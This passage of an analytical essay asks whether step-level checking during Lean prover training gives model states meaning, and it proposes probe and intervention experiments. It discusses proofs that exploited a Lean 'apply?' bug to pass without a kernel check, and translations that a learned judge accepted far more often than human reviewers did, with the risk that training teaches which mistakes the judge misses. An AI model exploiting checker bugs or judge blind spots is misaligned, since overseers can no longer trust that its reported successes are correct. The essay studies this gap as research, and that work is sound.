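English notes may gain content indirectly if they help the model write Lean. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that thinks in a hidden trace and then writes tactics with informal comments. It can read the comments later, but not the hidden trace. Early in training the developers forced it to write comments, and later it wrote them everywhere when trained on the reward alone. They conclude that the comments help, which is plausible, but a habit that neither helps nor hurts could also survive training. A test that removed the comments would be stronger evidence.

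Informal reasoning can help a prover without being correct. In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) found that provers sometimes succeeded despite incorrect informal reasoning. They compared a model's activations on about 7,400 pairs of proof steps, with and without an English explanation, and added the average difference to the activations while the model wrote new proofs. This raised one 7-billion-parameter prover's score on miniF2F from 28.7% to 32.4% and a stronger one's from 48.2% to 66.4%, but it also caused some new failures. So activations associated with informal reasoning can affect a formal proof, but the experiment doesn't show what any particular activation represents about the proof.

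### Whose standard is it?

Lean's designers chose its rules, and a model's developers decided to reward the model for following them. A critic could say that the steps Lean accepts are therefore correct by the developers' standard, and that the model has no standard of its own.

On selection theories such as Shea's, the source of the feedback doesn't matter much. Children also learn arithmetic from teachers who already know what counts as right, but they eventually notice mistakes when the teacher is away. We could test whether a model can do the same by withholding Lean's messages, putting a faulty line into the model's proof, and seeing whether it abandons the line. If it did, that would show that the model applies the standard itself, even if somebody else chose it.

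Training may also enforce a different standard from the one its designers intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let the "apply?" tactic report success without the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. If a training run rewards such lines, it selects for what a particular installation of Lean accepts rather than for proof. Developers can fix this in the software, which is easier than correcting a teacher's judgement.

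### Which states would gain content

According to these replies, checking steps affects different parts of the system in different ways. A lemma stated inside a Lean proof is a claim, but the tactic "linarith" is a command, which can succeed or fail but isn't true or false. Activations are part of the model's computation, while the proof state is part of Lean.

| State | Success semantics | Shea's account | Inherited meaning |
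|---|---|---|---|
| Proof state shown by Lean | Content for the model if it acts on the display | Content if its match with the open goals explains success | Already has it from Lean's notation |
| Stated lemma | Gains a success condition of its own | Gains content if writing it tracks what holds or can be proved | Already has it |
| Tactic | Success condition, but no truth condition | Closer to an instruction than a description | Meaning as a command |
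| Informal note | Gains content only if later steps rely on it | Gains content only if training selected it for what it tracks | Already has it |
| Activation before a step | Strong candidate for the belief behind the step | Strong candidate | None, as it has no public history |

On the theory that steps inherit their meaning, that meaning doesn't depend on rewards, so checking steps only certifies them. On the other two theories, checking could also give content, mostly to stated lemmas and the activations that produce them.

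### When the checker is another model

Many process rewards come from a trained judge instead of Lean. For example, Chen and colleagues trained a model to translate problems into Lean, criticise its own translation and try again. One judge model scored each criticism, and another scored the final translation after Lean had checked its form. On a test of 859 translations labelled by experts, the best language model judged 85.8% correctly.

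A step trained in this way may come to track the judge's approval, which can diverge from accuracy even without training, as Ospanov and colleagues' results show. When a translation model called Herald had one attempt at each miniF2F test problem, an automated judge accepted its translations on 49.6% of problems and human reviewers accepted them on 55.3%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge accepted a translation on 97.5% of problems, but the reviewers did so on only 62.7%. More attempts gave the model more chances to produce a wrong translation that the judge would accept. Training on the judge's verdict would probably widen this gap, because the model could learn which mistakes the judge misses.

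By Shea's test, if a state's correlation with approval explains its reward better than its correlation with a faithful translation does, the better candidate for its content is "the judge will pass this". Occasional mistakes by the judge don't give a state that content, just as a teacher's occasional marking errors don't turn a pupil's sums into claims about the teacher. A model can do little better than track the truth if the judge's mistakes are scattered, but it has a pattern to learn if the judge regularly passes false steps that read fluently.

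### An experiment that could separate the views

We could train three copies of one prover. The first would get a reward only for complete proofs. The other two would also get a score for each step, one from Lean and the other from a learned judge. Kim and Yun have already made much of the comparison between the first two. They used 10,000 theorems, and a training run took less than a day on four graphics processors. They measured how many theorems the models proved but did not examine the models' internal states.

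Kim and Yun's tactic scores would have to distinguish sound tactics from faulty ones more sharply. They tried lowering the score for faulty tactics from −0.1 to −0.5 while keeping it at −0.05 for sound ones. The miniF2F score stayed at 59.2%, and the ProofNet score fell from 19.0% to 18.6%. We may therefore learn little from proof scores about what the reward changes inside the model. The new experiment should also use a version of Lean without the "apply?" bug, which is present in the version Kim and Yun used, 4.9.

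Their models write an entire proof without access to Lean's proof states, so a model that keeps track of the open goals has to do so itself. Researchers could train a simple probe to predict, from the activations just before each tactic, whether the case x < 1 is still open, and another to predict whether the next lemma is true. Lean would supply the labels for open goals, and the researchers would test each probe on theorems that weren't used to train it. They should run the same probes on the starting model, which already encodes a lot about Lean.

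Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for a belief-like state, and each suggests a test.

- Accuracy: the probe should usually be right about which goals are open.
- Coherence: it should give the same result for "x < 1" and "it is not the case that 1 ≤ x". In their earlier work, probes for truth that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.
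- Uniformity: the same probe should work in algebra and in number theory.
- Use: changing the state should change the proof in the appropriate way.

To test whether the model uses this state, researchers could take a proof in which the case x < 1 is still open and alter the activations until the probe reads "closed". If the model relies on the state, it should move on to the second claim and leave the case unproved. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. In a proof where the model has wrongly treated the case as closed, changing the activations to "open" should make it return to the case.

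The most informative problems would be those where truth, Lean's verdict and the judge's approval don't all agree. Lean accepts (2 − 3) + 3 = 3 for natural numbers, but in ordinary arithmetic the result is 2. Lean rejects a true lemma if the tactic is too weak to prove it, and a judge might pass a fluent false lemma that Lean rejects. If the states in the third copy matched the judge's approval on these problems, and changing them changed the copy's steps, that would be evidence that the states track approval.

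If checking steps only certifies them, the first two copies should have much the same internal states at equal levels of skill. If it gives them content, the second copy should represent open goals and lemmas more accurately and rely on those representations more. The difference should be clearest in failed proofs that contain good steps, because an outcome reward penalises every step in them. Someone who thinks words inherit their meaning could accept either result, since neither would change the public meaning of the text.

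Several studies have tried parts of this design in other settings. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes probes that use a model's activations to predict which intermediate claims are provable, with a logic solver supplying the correct answers. This information was clearer in models with more layers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses probes to identify truth values in deduction problems and the type of operation in arithmetic problems.

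Other studies intervene on the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes activations from a written chain of thought and inserts them into a run where the model answers immediately. On average, 17% of these activations recovered the answer in one model and 28% in another. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that plays Othello, where probes recover the board from the activations and interventions test whether the network uses it. Similar probes failed on a network with random weights. Kirtania and Iyer use a similar method on provers, but they looked for a general effect of informal reasoning, not for states that represent particular goals or lemmas.

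*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that training a probe requires the right answers for the domain. Lean can provide these for open goals. The paper adds that the method suits states resembling beliefs and doesn't obviously extend to a model's goals. The experiment might therefore show what a model takes to be proved, but not what it is trying to do with its next tactic.
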